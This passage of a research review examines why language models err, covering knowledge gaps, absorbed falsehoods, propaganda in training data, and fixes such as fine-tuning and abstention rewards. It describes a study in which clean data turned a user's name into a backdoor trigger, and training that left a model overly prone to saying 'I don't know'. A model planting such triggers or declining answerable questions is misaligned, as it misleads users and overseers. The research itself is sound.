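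The belief also affected unrelated tasks. On factual questions that the models could answer correctly, those trained to react as if they were incapable said "I don't know" about three to six times as often as those trained on the opposite belief. Such a model has the facts but doesn't use them because of a belief it absorbed. Giving it the facts again would be the wrong remedy, even though it would seem to a user to have gaps in its knowledge.

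### Whom models trust

A rule about whom to trust can do more harm than a single false fact, because it affects how a model treats everything a source says. The model might judge a claim by how often it appears, how reliable its source has been, or surface features such as vocabulary.

How often a claim appears in training affects whether a model absorbs it. Churina and colleagues wrote both true and false answers in the same range of styles, from social media posts to academic prose, so style gave no clue to which was correct. The models' answers largely reflected the proportions of true and false answers in the training data. Learning this way is reasonable when most people who write about a subject are right, but it fails when a mistake is popular.

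In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, Guan (2026) described sources to six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to test how surface features and reliability affect trust. One experiment used meaningless but impressive-sounding statements, such as one describing the cosmos as "an interface between faith and empathy." The models rated each statement's credibility, either as themselves or in the role of a survey participant. People find the same statements more credible from a physicist than from a spiritual leader, rating them 4.3 and 3.7 on a 7-point scale. In ten of twelve combinations of model and role, the models found the spiritual leader more credible.

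Guan then rewrote the statements with terms such as "entropy" and "decoherence." The new versions were just as meaningless, but ten of the twelve combinations now favored the physicist. The models were judging whether the words suited the speaker. Qwen3.5 and Llama 3.3, answering as themselves, gave the original statements the lowest possible rating when they were attributed to a physicist and 4 or more when they were attributed to a spiritual leader. With only two statements of each kind, the exact sizes of these differences mean little, but most of the models showed the reversal.

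Models can also use evidence of a source's reliability. In another of Guan's experiments, two villagers forecast the level of a river for 20 weeks, and one was right 18 times and the other 10. All six models gave more credence to new forecasts from the more accurate villager, by 16 to 41 points out of 100. Five also trusted that villager more on claims about hidden natural causes, such as a claim that goat pens were the source of a fever. But the forecasting record added almost nothing to the models' credence when the same villager blamed spirits of the burial ground.

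This caution is partly sensible, since the models already considered the claims about spirits very unlikely. However, skill at forecasting a river is little evidence about what causes a fever, whether the proposed cause is a goat or a spirit. When Guan asked the models to answer as villagers in a place where spirits exist, they gave the claims about spirits higher initial ratings. Four of the five models still gave the forecaster's record much less weight on those claims, apparently because they were applying a rule about which subjects a track record covers.

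Guan's experiments show how models treat sources in a prompt, but models may weigh sources differently while they learn from a corpus. The experiments also don't show where the models' rules for weighing sources came from. Guan describes work by Ashkinaze and colleagues that separates misjudging a source's reliability from failing to use a correct judgment, which is close to the difference between a bad rule and unused knowledge.

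### Do absorbed falsehoods resist evaluation?

According to Stanovich, contaminated mindware often lasts because it discourages people from checking it. Popular myths don't seem to affect models this way. Koopman and Zuccon had a model write a passage explaining why each of their 50 statements is a myth, then included the passage when they asked about the statement again. Three of the four models then accepted none of the myths, and GPT-4o accepted 8 percent. They conclude that the models already had the knowledge to refute the myths.

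Passages that defended the myths also worked. They led Llama 3.3 to accept 65 percent of the myths, Gemini 51 percent and GPT-4o 41 percent, while Llama 4 accepted only 4 percent. Most of the models followed whichever passage they were given. They were easy to move toward a myth or away from it, whereas a person who cherishes a false belief is hard to move away from it.

There is better evidence that models have learned rules that protect other people's beliefs. In a third experiment, Guan had the models play survey participants who held a religious or scientific belief without knowing how the thing they believed in works. A trusted expert then called the mechanism "a mystery." Real participants lost confidence in both kinds of belief, by 0.6 points out of 7 for religious ones and 1.1 for scientific ones. The models lowered their confidence in scientific beliefs by 1.0 to 1.6 points and hardly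 changed their confidence in religious ones. They exaggerated a human norm that some beliefs don't need an explanation. But because the models were playing a role, the result shows how they expect believers to reason and may not affect what they assert themselves.

The trained belief in being incapable comes closest to what Stanovich describes. Wu and colleagues found that it persisted when they gave the model a different role. A model that says "I don't know" also never gives the correct answer that would count against the belief. Avoiding the attempt preserves such a belief in a person, but a model would keep it even after answering correctly, because its weights don't change from one task to the next.

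For the same reason, an absorbed falsehood can persist without any defense against criticism. Further training may not remove it if the new text doesn't address it. When Tian and Rizoiu continued training Qwen models on text that didn't mention the countries being tested, the models gave a false capital for 146 of 165 prompts, up from 121.

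## How can one tell which problem a model has?

The most direct way to tell is to search the model's training corpus. If the corpus hardly mentions a subject, a wrong answer probably reflects a gap. If many documents endorse a false claim, the model may have absorbed it. But the developers of the strongest models don't publish their corpora, so researchers usually have to rely on the model's answers alone. Wrong answers that change each time the question is repeated are fairly good evidence that the model has no settled belief. A wrong answer that stays the same is harder to interpret, because a model can also fill a gap with the same guess every time.

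### Searching the corpus

Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025), in *Diagnosing our datasets*, looked for both problems in three public corpora, Dolma, C4 and RedPajama. To find gaps, they took 100 abbreviations from hospital discharge notes and asked models what each one meant. "AVSS" stands for "afebrile, vital signs stable", meaning the patient has no fever and a steady pulse, breathing and blood pressure. It appears 10,766 times in the notes but in only about 12 Dolma documents, and they found no uses in the other two corpora. Every model they tested except Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed on it. Claude's training corpus is not public, so the abbreviation may be more common there, or the model may have needed fewer examples to learn it.

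How common an abbreviation is in hospitals correlates only weakly (0.15) with how common it is online. On a second set of 147 abbreviations and meanings, models did better on an abbreviation when more documents in the corpus used it with the meaning being tested, with correlations of 0.56 to 0.72. A model's own training corpus predicted its accuracy no better than the other two corpora did, probably because all three draw on similar websites. A public corpus can therefore serve as a rough guide to the gaps in a model whose training corpus is secret.

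To find falsehoods, Jia and colleagues chose 12 disputed or debunked medical claims. For each claim, they collected up to 100 documents in which its two key terms, such as "vaccines" and "autism", appeared close together. GPT-4o then judged whether each document endorsed the claim, opposed it or did neither. The supporting ratio leaves out the documents that take no side:

supporting ratio = endorsing documents / (endorsing documents + opposing documents)

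The researchers also estimated how many documents in the whole corpus endorse each claim. These are some of the results for Dolma:

| Claimed link | Supporting ratio | Estimated endorsing documents |
|--|--|--|
| Magnet therapy and relief of arthritis | 66% | 330 |
| Fluoride and cancer | 61% | 5,000 |
| Vaccines and autism | 31% | 46,000 |
| 5G and COVID | 13% | 7,000 |
| Vaccines and microchips | 4% | 330 |

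The claimed link between vaccines and autism has by far the most endorsing documents, but more than twice as many oppose it. Some documents also oppose true claims. Of the Dolma documents that take a side on whether the measles vaccine is safe and effective, 17 percent say it isn't.

The ratio tracked the models' answers better than the raw count did. Three models trained on these corpora all failed to deny the claims about magnets and fluoride, which had the highest ratios. Across the claims, endorsement correlated at 0.28 with the ratio and −0.20 with the count. Both correlations are weak, and with 12 claims either could easily be due to chance. But the result fits the experiment by Churina and colleagues, in which models' answers nearly matched the mix of true and false text they had learned from.

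The wording of the question also affected the answers. When Jia and colleagues asked four models whether there was any evidence that chelation therapy (a treatment for metal poisoning) treats cancer, all four correctly answered that there was no reliable evidence. Asked *how* chelation therapy treats cancer, one model stated that doctors use it for cancer and two others hinted that it might work. Across all the claims, questions that presupposed the claim raised the share of supportive answers from 10 to 31 percent (from about 5 to 15 of 48 answers). A model that rejects a claim in one answer and endorses it in the next doesn't believe the claim. It has learned the refutation but fails to use it, and a search of the corpus could not reveal that failure.

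These four models had only 7 to 11 billion parameters, and newer ones may behave differently. GPT-4o may also have mislabeled some documents. With at most 100 documents per claim, a ratio of 61 percent could be off by 10 points in either direction even if every label was right.

### Signs in the answers

Without the corpus, researchers can look for five signs. If gaps and absorbed falsehoods worked in the simplest way, they would produce these results:

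| Sign | Gap | Absorbed falsehood |
|--|--|--|
| Answers to the same question, asked repeatedly | Wrong in different ways | Wrong in the same way |
| Confidence in the wrong answer | Low | High |
| Larger models trained on the same corpus | Fewer errors | As many errors, or more |
| Response to a reliable source | Accepts it | Resists it |
| Internal activity | Little sign of recall | Resembles the recall of a fact |

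Most studies that test these signs were designed to detect errors rather than find their causes, so they are only indirect evidence about how to tell which problem a model has.

### Scattered and uniform errors

DeepSeek-V3's three different birthdays for Adam Kalai show the scatter that a gap should produce. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, devised a way to measure it. They ask a model the same question ten times and group the answers by meaning. In the simplest version, p is the share of answers in each group, and the spread is:

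semantic entropy = −Σ p ln p

The entropy is 0 if all ten answers mean the same thing, 0.69 if they split evenly between two meanings, and 2.3 if all ten have different meanings.

Across 30 combinations of models and tests, this method predicted errors with an average AUROC of 0.79. AUROC is the chance that a method rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen correct one, so random guessing would score 0.5. Farquhar and colleagues point out that their method can't catch errors that a model has learned from false text and repeats consistently.

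But scattered answers don't prove that a fact is missing. In one of their examples, a model sometimes named the correct target of the cancer drug sotorasib and sometimes a similar mutation. A model that is right some of the time has learned something about the subject. A model that learned from conflicting documents might also alternate between the true answer and the false one.

Uniform errors are even more ambiguous. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked models each question 15 more times and picked out the errors that never changed. Semantic entropy was useless for detecting them (AUROC 0.36 to 0.54). Models trained on similar websites should share the errors that come from popular falsehoods. Yet when Qwen2.5-14B made a uniform error, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same one only 9.6 percent of the time. The Llama model is five times as large and could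 probably answer more of the questions correctly, which would reduce the overlap, but the figure still suggests that many uniform errors don't come from popular misconceptions. Tan and colleagues leave their cause open.

Studies that use multiple-choice questions find much more agreement. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models answered wrongly, they picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that accurate models, and models from the same developer, are especially likely to agree when they are wrong. But a multiple-choice question offers only a few wrong answers, and one of them may be more tempting than the rest.

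The multiple-choice format can itself create patterns in models' errors. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) compared 24 models and rotated the order of the options. Apart from differences in overall skill, the largest pattern in the errors followed the option's letter rather than its content, and it depended mainly on one very small model. Agreement between models is therefore better evidence when they write their own answers.

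A model can also make the same error every time because it fills a gap with an obvious default. In medical notes, "AMA" can mean "advanced maternal age" but often means "against medical advice". Jia and colleagues found that the two smallest LLaMA models never gave "advanced maternal age" when it was correct, while the largest gave it 94 percent of the time. If the small models defaulted to a more common meaning, they would have made the same mistake every time without having read anything false.

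### Confidence and model size

In *Delusions of Large Language Models*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) call a wrong answer a "delusion" if the model gives it with more confidence than its average correct answer. The share of errors that qualify depends on how researchers measure confidence. On one trivia test, 20 percent of Llama-3.1-8B's errors were delusions when they measured confidence by how often the model repeated the answer, 26 percent when they used the probability it gave the answer, and up to 69 percent when they asked it to state its confidence.

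To find out where confident errors come from, Xu and colleagues trained models on facts about fictional things, so that earlier knowledge couldn't interfere. As they added false text, confident errors increased more when the text repeated one wrong answer than when it contained many different ones. This supports treating a confident error as a sign that the model has learned a falsehood.

But some confident errors appeared even when all the training text was true. The training data contained an average of 27 similar questions per error, all with the same answer, which the model had apparently carried over to a question where it was wrong. Retraining the model without the most similar examples cut confident errors from 0.7 to 0.1 percent of all answers. *HACK* (2025) avoids equating confidence with knowledge by classifying errors separately by whether the model has the relevant knowledge and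 by how certain it is.

Model size is a better guide, at least among models that differ in little else. Larger models in the LLaMA family, which were all trained on the same corpus, got more of the hospital abbreviations right, but the largest GPT-3 models repeated more popular misconceptions than the smaller ones. Tan and colleagues found the same contrast on science questions, where scattered errors became much rarer as models grew, while uniform errors stayed about as common or increased slightly.

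A newer and larger model has usually also had different training data and more fine-tuning, so a drop in errors doesn't show that the earlier model had a gap. Models may also give the same answer more often as they grow. Some errors that were scattered in a small model could then become uniform in a large one, even if the large model hasn't learned any new falsehood.

### Supplied sources and internal activity

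If a model corrects an error when given a source, that is not evidence that the error came from a gap rather than an absorbed falsehood. It would be evidence if models resisted correction of absorbed falsehoods, as people often do with false beliefs. When Xu and colleagues gave three models 20 relevant passages with each trivia question, confident errors fell by 65 to 72 percent and ordinary errors by 55 to 69 percent, so the confident errors were no harder to correct. In Koopman and Zuccon's study of psychological myths, models mostly followed whichever passage they received, true or false.

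Researchers can learn more by using a prompt that adds no facts. Simhi and colleagues tried instructing models to be factual, which helped almost only with facts the models had learned. Such an instruction can therefore distinguish gaps from knowledge a model has but doesn't use, though it doesn't identify falsehoods.

Researchers can also examine the values a model computes while it answers. A probe is a small program that learns to predict something from these values, such as whether an answer is correct. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, tested probes on two kinds of error. They asked two small models 12,293 factual questions, then blocked the flow of information from the name of the person or thing in each question. If blocking it changed the probabilities behind a wrong answer more than for the average correct answer, the model had relied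 on something it had learned about that person or thing.

A model that says Barack Obama was born in Chicago is making one kind of error. He was born in Honolulu, but his name often appears near "Chicago" in true text because he lived and worked there. A model makes the other kind of error when it invents a birthplace for an obscure person about whom it has learned almost nothing. In Llama-3-8B, 84 percent of errors were of this second kind.

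Probes distinguished Llama's invented answers from its correct ones with AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.93. For errors based on a learned association, the AUROCs were only 0.58 to 0.69. Part of this difference comes from how the researchers sorted the errors, but the difference also appeared in parts of the model that they hadn't used for sorting.

The probes evidently detected whether the model was recalling something, not whether what it recalled was true. They are therefore a reasonable test for gaps, but they can't show that a model has absorbed a falsehood, because the association between Obama and Chicago is accurate. The distinction still matters in practice. When Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to decline questions it got wrong, it learned to decline 82 percent of new questions that led to invented answers, but only 33 percent of those that led to errors based on associations.

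Other probes look for the correct answer inside a model that gives a wrong one. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) found that simple probes often chose the right option when the model didn't. The difference was larger on tests of reasoning and truthfulness than on tests of factual knowledge, which suggests that in many errors on truthfulness tests, the model has the knowledge but doesn't use it. But researchers train these probes on correct answers, so a probe may succeed by using information in a way the model never does.

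### Data voids

In a dispute about Russian propaganda, researchers attributed chatbots' false answers to a gap, although the cause had looked like contamination. The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites. They republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on false claims from the network. Gizmodo reports that the chatbots repeated the claims in 34 percent of responses, debunked them in 48 percent and gave no answer in the rest. NewsGuard concluded that the network was "grooming" language models by flooding the web with falsehoods for them to learn or find.

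Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, disputed this. A data void is a topic on which reliable sources have published little, so a search turns up mostly unreliable ones. The researchers asked ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 13 questions, four times in each of two cities, and collected 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5 percent) supported a false claim, and 34 (8 percent) cited a Pravda site, usually while casting doubt on the claim.

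All 34 citations came in response to narrow questions, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. There were none in response to the three broad questions, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine, all of which mainstream news outlets have covered thoroughly. Alyukov and colleagues argue that successful grooming would have produced citations on both kinds of question.

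The evidence for data voids is weaker than it looks from the totals. Copilot produced 28 of the 34 citations of Pravda sites. Five of the ten narrow questions led to citations and none of the three broad ones did, but that difference could easily arise by chance. Data voids also can't have caused most of the false answers by leading models to cite Pravda sites, because 14 of the 21 false answers came from Gemini, which never cited one.

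Alyukov and colleagues doubt that the chatbots were guessing, partly because different chatbots supported the same false claims. But the questions were yes-or-no, so any two wrong answers to the same question had to agree. They describe their study as preliminary, and they can't rule out that propagandists deliberately target data voids.

NewsGuard does not appear to have published a formal reply. In *'Data Voids' Cause AI Models to Spread Russian Disinformation*, its co-chief executive, Gordon Crovitz, also blames data voids. According to Lawfare, some falsehoods fill data voids and others come from deliberate attempts to corrupt the models.

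The two explanations are compatible. In the terms of Jia and colleagues' audit, a data void is a topic with few documents and a high supporting ratio. Magnet therapy comes close, with only about 330 endorsing documents but a supporting ratio of 66 percent. The lack of reliable text is a gap and the false text is contamination, so a model that repeats the claim may have both problems.

### Searched text and trained beliefs

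The chatbots in both studies could search the web. A citation shows that a chatbot found a page during the conversation, but not whether the underlying model learned the claim in training. If the falsehood came only from the search, blocking the site would remove it. Asking the same question with search turned off is a simple way to check, although Alyukov and colleagues let each chatbot decide whether to search.

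There is some evidence that propaganda also reaches training data. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, found that Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use, held 37 English-language Pravda articles in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The lab then gave a version of Llama 3.1 405B without fine-tuning the opening sentence of a 2023 article from the Russian state outlet RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. The model completed the article almost word for word.

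The lab couldn't run the same test on most Pravda articles, because they appeared after the model's training data ended in December 2023. It also couldn't get the model to reproduce text from another Russian operation, even though Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of that operation's pages. A text's presence in the archive therefore doesn't guarantee that a model learned it, perhaps because developers filter the archive before training.

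Reciting an article isn't the same as believing it either. A model may be able to complete a famous speech without endorsing anything in it. To find out whether Llama believed the claim about the laboratories, researchers would have to test the model on other questions and tasks, without prompting it with the article's opening words.

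## What does adding knowledge or instruction fix?

Adding knowledge closes many gaps, provided the new text covers what the model lacks. Models trained on hospital notes tend to understand hospital abbreviations better, and small models can learn a method of reasoning from examples and use it on new tasks. But learning new facts can damage a model's knowledge of old ones. When nobody can supply the missing fact, developers can teach the model to say it doesn't know. Adding correct text is a much less reliable way to fix contamination. It often leaves the damage in place, and in some experiments it made harmful training data more effective.

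### Medical training

Jia and colleagues used their 100 hospital abbreviations to compare seven models that had been trained further on medical text with the general models they were built from.

| Medical model | Built from | Accuracy of the general model | Accuracy of the medical model |
|--|--|--|--|
| MeLLaMA 13B | Llama 2 | 61% | 84% |
| Meditron 8B | Llama 2 | 49% | 62% |
| Meditron 70B | Llama 2 | 73% | 81% |
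| Clinical Camel 70B | Llama 2 | 73% | 80% |
| MedAlpaca 7B | Alpaca | 50% | 52% |
| OpenBioLLM 8B | Llama 3 | 64% | 64% |
| OpenBioLLM 70B | Llama 3 | 83% | 80% |

MeLLaMA gained the most, and it is the only one of the seven known to have trained on hospital notes. It did especially well on abbreviations that are common in notes and rare online. The notes came from the same hospital database as the test, so MeLLaMA had probably already seen most of the abbreviations used in context. Meditron, which learned from journal articles and clinical guidelines, gained 8 to 13 points.

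The two models built on Llama 3 did not improve (a three-point drop is only three questions). Llama 3 may already have known whatever they could learn about abbreviations from their medical training text. But OpenBioLLM's developers haven't disclosed that text, so it may not have covered abbreviations at all.

Medical training did not clearly make models less likely to endorse falsehoods. The medical models endorsed disputed claims, such as that magnets relieve arthritis, in 17 percent of answers to direct questions and 27 percent of answers to questions that presupposed the claim. General models did so in 10 and 31 percent, respectively. Averaged over the two kinds of question, both groups endorsed the claims about a fifth of the time.

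This was not a controlled test, so it doesn't establish that medical text fills gaps but leaves false beliefs in place. Only one of the medical models, MedAlpaca, was built from one of the four general models in the comparison, so differences in size, pretraining and fine-tuning could have hidden an effect of medical training or created the appearance of one. The test also used only 12 claims, and nobody checked whether the added medical text mentioned them. A better test would put the same questions to one model before and after medical training, and to a second copy trained on text that rebuts the claims.

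### New facts at the expense of old ones

MeLLaMA and Meditron learned from large amounts of running text, as in pretraining. Fine-tuning a model on a question and its answer takes less compute and can also add a fact. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) found that this has a side effect.

They first sorted thousands of questions by whether a version of Google's PaLM 2 already knew the answers. They put each question to the model with ten different sets of example questions and collected 17 answers each time. If all 170 answers were wrong, they classed the fact as unknown. Then they fine-tuned the model on mixtures of known and unknown facts, and tested it on other questions that it could answer only from what it had learned in pretraining.

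The model learned to answer the questions about known facts quickly and the unknown ones much more slowly. Accuracy on the test questions was highest after five to ten passes through the training set, when the model had picked up most of the known facts and few of the unknown ones. As it went on to learn the rest, its accuracy fell. A simple equation described the pattern well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

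K is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned to answer, and U is the same share for unknown facts. Suppose half of the examples are known facts and half are unknown. Once the model has learned all the known facts and none of the unknown ones, the equation gives an accuracy of about 40.6 percent. Once it has learned the unknown facts too, the predicted accuracy falls to 36.4 percent, slightly below its starting value.

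The damage was worst when all the training facts were unknown. After 50 passes, the model correctly answered only 56 percent of test questions about facts it had originally known perfectly, compared with 96 percent at its best point in training. Stopping early avoided most of this loss, but the model then learned few of the new facts.

Fine-tuning did help with facts the model half knew. The model scored 43.6 percent on the test when trained only on facts it had sometimes got right before training, against 40.5 percent when trained only on facts it had always got right. Most of the improvement was on other half-known facts. Practice seems to have helped Bishop and colleagues' students in a similar way.

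In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models to find the cause of the damage. Fine-tuning on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts cut accuracy on other known facts by about 15 points from its peak. Accuracy stayed high when they left out the unknown facts, so those facts caused the drop, not fine-tuning itself.

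There were three plausible explanations for why learning new facts makes a model forget old ones. The model might learn to give an answer whether or not it knows one, because every training example contains an answer. It might run out of capacity to store facts, or the new facts might disturb old ones that it stores in a similar way. To test these explanations, Kaplan and colleagues taught a model invented facts about places. Some places had names that sound like cities, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb42". After learning that Bergadena is in Greece, the model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. Facts about coded places caused almost no forgetting, even when there were a million of them. If the model had run out of capacity or had simply learned to answer everything, facts about coded places should have caused as much forgetting as facts about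 named ones.

Self-distillation prevented most of the loss. The researchers saved a copy of the model after one pass of training on known facts, then penalized the model for drifting from that copy's predictions while it learned the new ones. The model learned almost as many new facts as without the penalty, and its accuracy on old ones fell by only about 2 points. Updating only the attention layers, which mostly move information between words, also protected the old facts. But the model then learned only 1 percent of the new ones, so this method is useful only to developers who want to teach a task without teaching facts.

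These models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, but the result shows that filling a gap in a model's knowledge can make it lose related knowledge. By contrast, there was no sign that Fong and colleagues' lessons made people forget what they already knew.

### Teaching a method

Stanovich's idea of a mindware gap fits a missing method better than a missing fact. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) tried to teach models to revise their beliefs in response to evidence, as Bayes' theorem requires.

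In their task, a model acts as a booking assistant for a simulated traveler. In each of five rounds, it sees three flights that differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and recommends one. It is then told which one the traveler wanted. The traveler never states preferences, so the model has to infer them from the choices. A traveler who picks an expensive direct flight over a cheap one with two stops probably cares more about stops than price, but may have picked it only for its departure time.

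Random guessing would be right a third of the time. A program that applies Bayes' theorem exactly starts with 624 possible sets of preferences, all equally likely, and after each choice gives more weight to the sets that fit it. It was right 58 percent of the time after one round and 81 percent after five. Most language models hardly improved between the first round and the last. Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 51 percent, human participants reached 47 percent, and Gemma 2 9B stayed at 37 percent. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* explains that untrained models often fall back on a simple rule, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option.

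The researchers then fine-tuned three models on each of two sets of examples. One set showed an assistant that always recommended the right flight. The other showed the recommendations of the Bayesian program, which were often wrong in early rounds. Training on the program's recommendations worked better. The table gives accuracy after the fifth round for flights and hotels, and accuracy on the shopping task, though the models were trained only on flights.

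| Model and training | Flights | Hotels | Web shopping |
|--|--|--|--|
| Gemma 2 9B, untrained | 37% | 37% | 54% |
| Trained on right answers | 61% | 53% | 61% |
| Trained on the program's guesses | 76% | 66% | 73% |
| Llama 3 8B, untrained | 38% | 41% | 59% |
| Trained on right answers | 62% | 56% | 63% |
| Trained on the program's guesses | 75% | 65% | 70% |

An assistant that picks the right flight in the first round is using information the model can't see, so the model learns nothing from that choice about how to reason from evidence. The program's guess shows what a good reasoner would conclude from the evidence so far. Similarly, the algebra mistakes that Liu and colleagues studied were easier to learn from worked steps than from answers.

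The improvement on shopping is the best evidence that the models learned a method. The shopping task used real products with long descriptions and was structured quite differently from the flight task. Training directly on shopping examples worked better, so the transfer was incomplete.

The models may not have had a gap in the strict sense, since their pretraining data surely covered Bayes' theorem. But neither asking them to reason step by step nor giving them 30 rounds instead of five helped much, which suggests that they were not merely failing to apply a skill they had. Like the students who took a course in formal logic, they may have learned the rule in a form they couldn't use. Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and leave open whether larger models or models trained to reason at length would benefit.

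### Teaching a model to admit ignorance

Some knowledge gaps can't be filled, because no corpus contains every private person's birthday and some questions have no known answer. A model can still avoid a false statement by saying "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that models often guess instead because developers select and train them with tests that reward guessing.

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know", so a guess can raise the score but never lower it. Even a random guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular tests gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth gave partial credit, but possibly less than for a passable answer containing falsehoods.

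They propose that each question should state how sure the model must be before it answers. If the required confidence is t, a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A model whose answer has a probability p of being right then expects to score

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. For a required confidence of 75 percent, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.)

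Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions, and both know the answers to 60. The first says it doesn't know the remaining 40, while the second guesses and gets 10 of them right.

| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Score without a penalty | Score with a penalty of 3 |
|--|--|--|--|--|--|
| Model that guesses | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70 | −20 |
| Model that admits ignorance | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 |

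The usual scoring favors models that guess, which gives developers who want to top the rankings a reason to prefer them. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, May 2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that the penalty for wrong answers should be built into the tests developers already compete on, because all the tests that reward guessing would outweigh a separate test for hallucination. They also want the instructions to state how much confidence an answer requires, so that a model can adjust to each question. If the penalty is hidden, the best policy depends on a number the model isn't given.

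*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same idea to training. The usual method gives a model a high reward for a right answer, a low one for a wrong answer and something in between for "I don't know". The paper reports that changing the middle reward lets developers directly control the trade-off between accuracy and hallucination. Developers therefore have to choose how many right answers to give up.

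A badly chosen reward can teach a model to say "I don't know" too often. *KARL* (2026) describes this "abstention trap" in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. During training, the model writes several answers to each question and learns from the differences between their rewards. Early on, most of its attempts are wrong, so "I don't know" is the safest reply. Once every answer in the group is "I don't know", the rewards are all equal, so the model can't learn which questions it could have answered.

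One way around this is to adjust the reward during training, using the model's several attempts at a question to estimate whether it knows the answer. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) did this without any loss of accuracy, but it beat a fixed reward on only 17 of 31 sets of questions.

Admitting ignorance is a remedy for gaps, but it depends on the model being unsure. A model that has learned a falsehood may be 95 percent confident in it, and at that confidence even the 3-point penalty gives it no reason to decline to answer. Similarly, when Cheang and colleagues tried to teach a model to decline questions, the training worked much better on invented answers than on errors that came from a learned association.

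### Clean data after junk

In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) damaged four models with posts from Twitter (now X), then tested whether training them on good text would repair the harm.

They defined junk in two ways. The first definition covered short, popular posts, with fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, reposts and replies. The comparison posts were long and had no likes, reposts or replies. The second covered posts that GPT-4o mini judged superficial or sensational, including conspiracy theories and exaggerated claims. Neither definition required a post to be false, so junk is at best a loose analogue of contaminated mindware.

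The popular posts did more harm. After continued pretraining on about 1.2 million tokens of them, Llama 3 8B's accuracy on a set of difficult school science questions fell from 77.2 percent to 57.2 percent. Training the same model on the long, unpopular posts lowered its accuracy to 72.1 percent, so about a quarter of the drop was not due to junk.

In most of the new errors, the model skipped reasoning. It answered without thinking the question through, or made a plan and left out steps. It had apparently learned this habit from short posts that rarely explain anything. In Stanovich's terms, this looks more like miserliness than a false belief, though here the training text caused it.

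The researchers then tried to repair the model by training it on up to 50,000 examples of instructions and good answers, with almost five times as many tokens as the junk, and separately on up to 2.4 million tokens of ordinary web text. The instructions helped more than the web text, but the model did not fully recover. The table shows how many points below the original model it remained.

| Test | After junk | After the best repair |
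|--|--|--|
| Science questions with reasoning | 20.0 | 17.3 |
| Finding and combining information in long texts | 22.9 | 9.0 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 27.4 | 17.4 |

Criticism from another model worked better than retraining in one respect: it reduced skipped steps more. Over six rounds in which GPT-4o mini told the damaged model what was wrong with its reasoning, the damaged model skipped steps about as rarely as the original model. When the damaged model criticized its own reasoning, it did worse than with no criticism, so it could not diagnose the problem unaided.

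The repair used general text that was not aimed at the damage, and little of it compared with pretraining. A larger or better-chosen set might have worked. Timing may also matter. When Xing and colleagues mixed one part good posts with four parts sensational ones from the start, the model scored 77.6 percent on the science questions, as well as it had before training, compared with 67.7 percent for sensational posts alone. The same proportion of good posts only partly offset the harm from popular posts, and the model scored 64.1 percent.

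Adding good general text can also leave specific falsehoods uncorrected, as Tian and Rizoiu found with their false capitals. To correct a particular belief, developers can instead fine-tune a model on text about that belief.

### When clean data strengthens bad data

Mixing correct text with false text usually weakens the falsehood, as it did in the experiment by Churina and colleagues. But Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that clean data can also strengthen it. They named the effect after homeopathy, a pseudoscience whose practitioners believe that diluting a remedy makes it stronger.

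One of their experiments uses harmless data about birds. The "poison" consists of 600 examples in which a user called Michael asks for the name of a bird and gets a name that was used in 1838 but is now obsolete, such as "Swallow-tailed Hawk". In the clean examples, users called Alice or James ask the same thing and get a current name, such as "Sharp-shinned Hawk". The researchers then asked the trained model general questions unrelated to birds and counted how often it answered like someone from the 19th century.

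Qwen3-8B did so in 8.1 percent of its answers to Michael when trained on the poison alone. The figure rose to 71.9 percent when 20,000 clean examples were added, while answers to people with other names stayed mostly modern. The clean data had turned "Michael" into the trigger of a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when a certain cue is present.

In the poisoned examples, bird questions and the name Michael always occur together, so the model can't tell which of them calls for old-fashioned language. Training tends to link the language to the more prominent feature, the bird question, so little of the old style appears in conversations about other topics, even when they include the name Michael. The clean examples show that bird questions by themselves do not call for old-fashioned names, which leaves Michael as the explanation. The 19th-century style can then appear in a conversation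 on any topic if it includes his name.

Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple statistical model. The strength of the unwanted trait when the trigger appears, on a scale from 0 to 1, is

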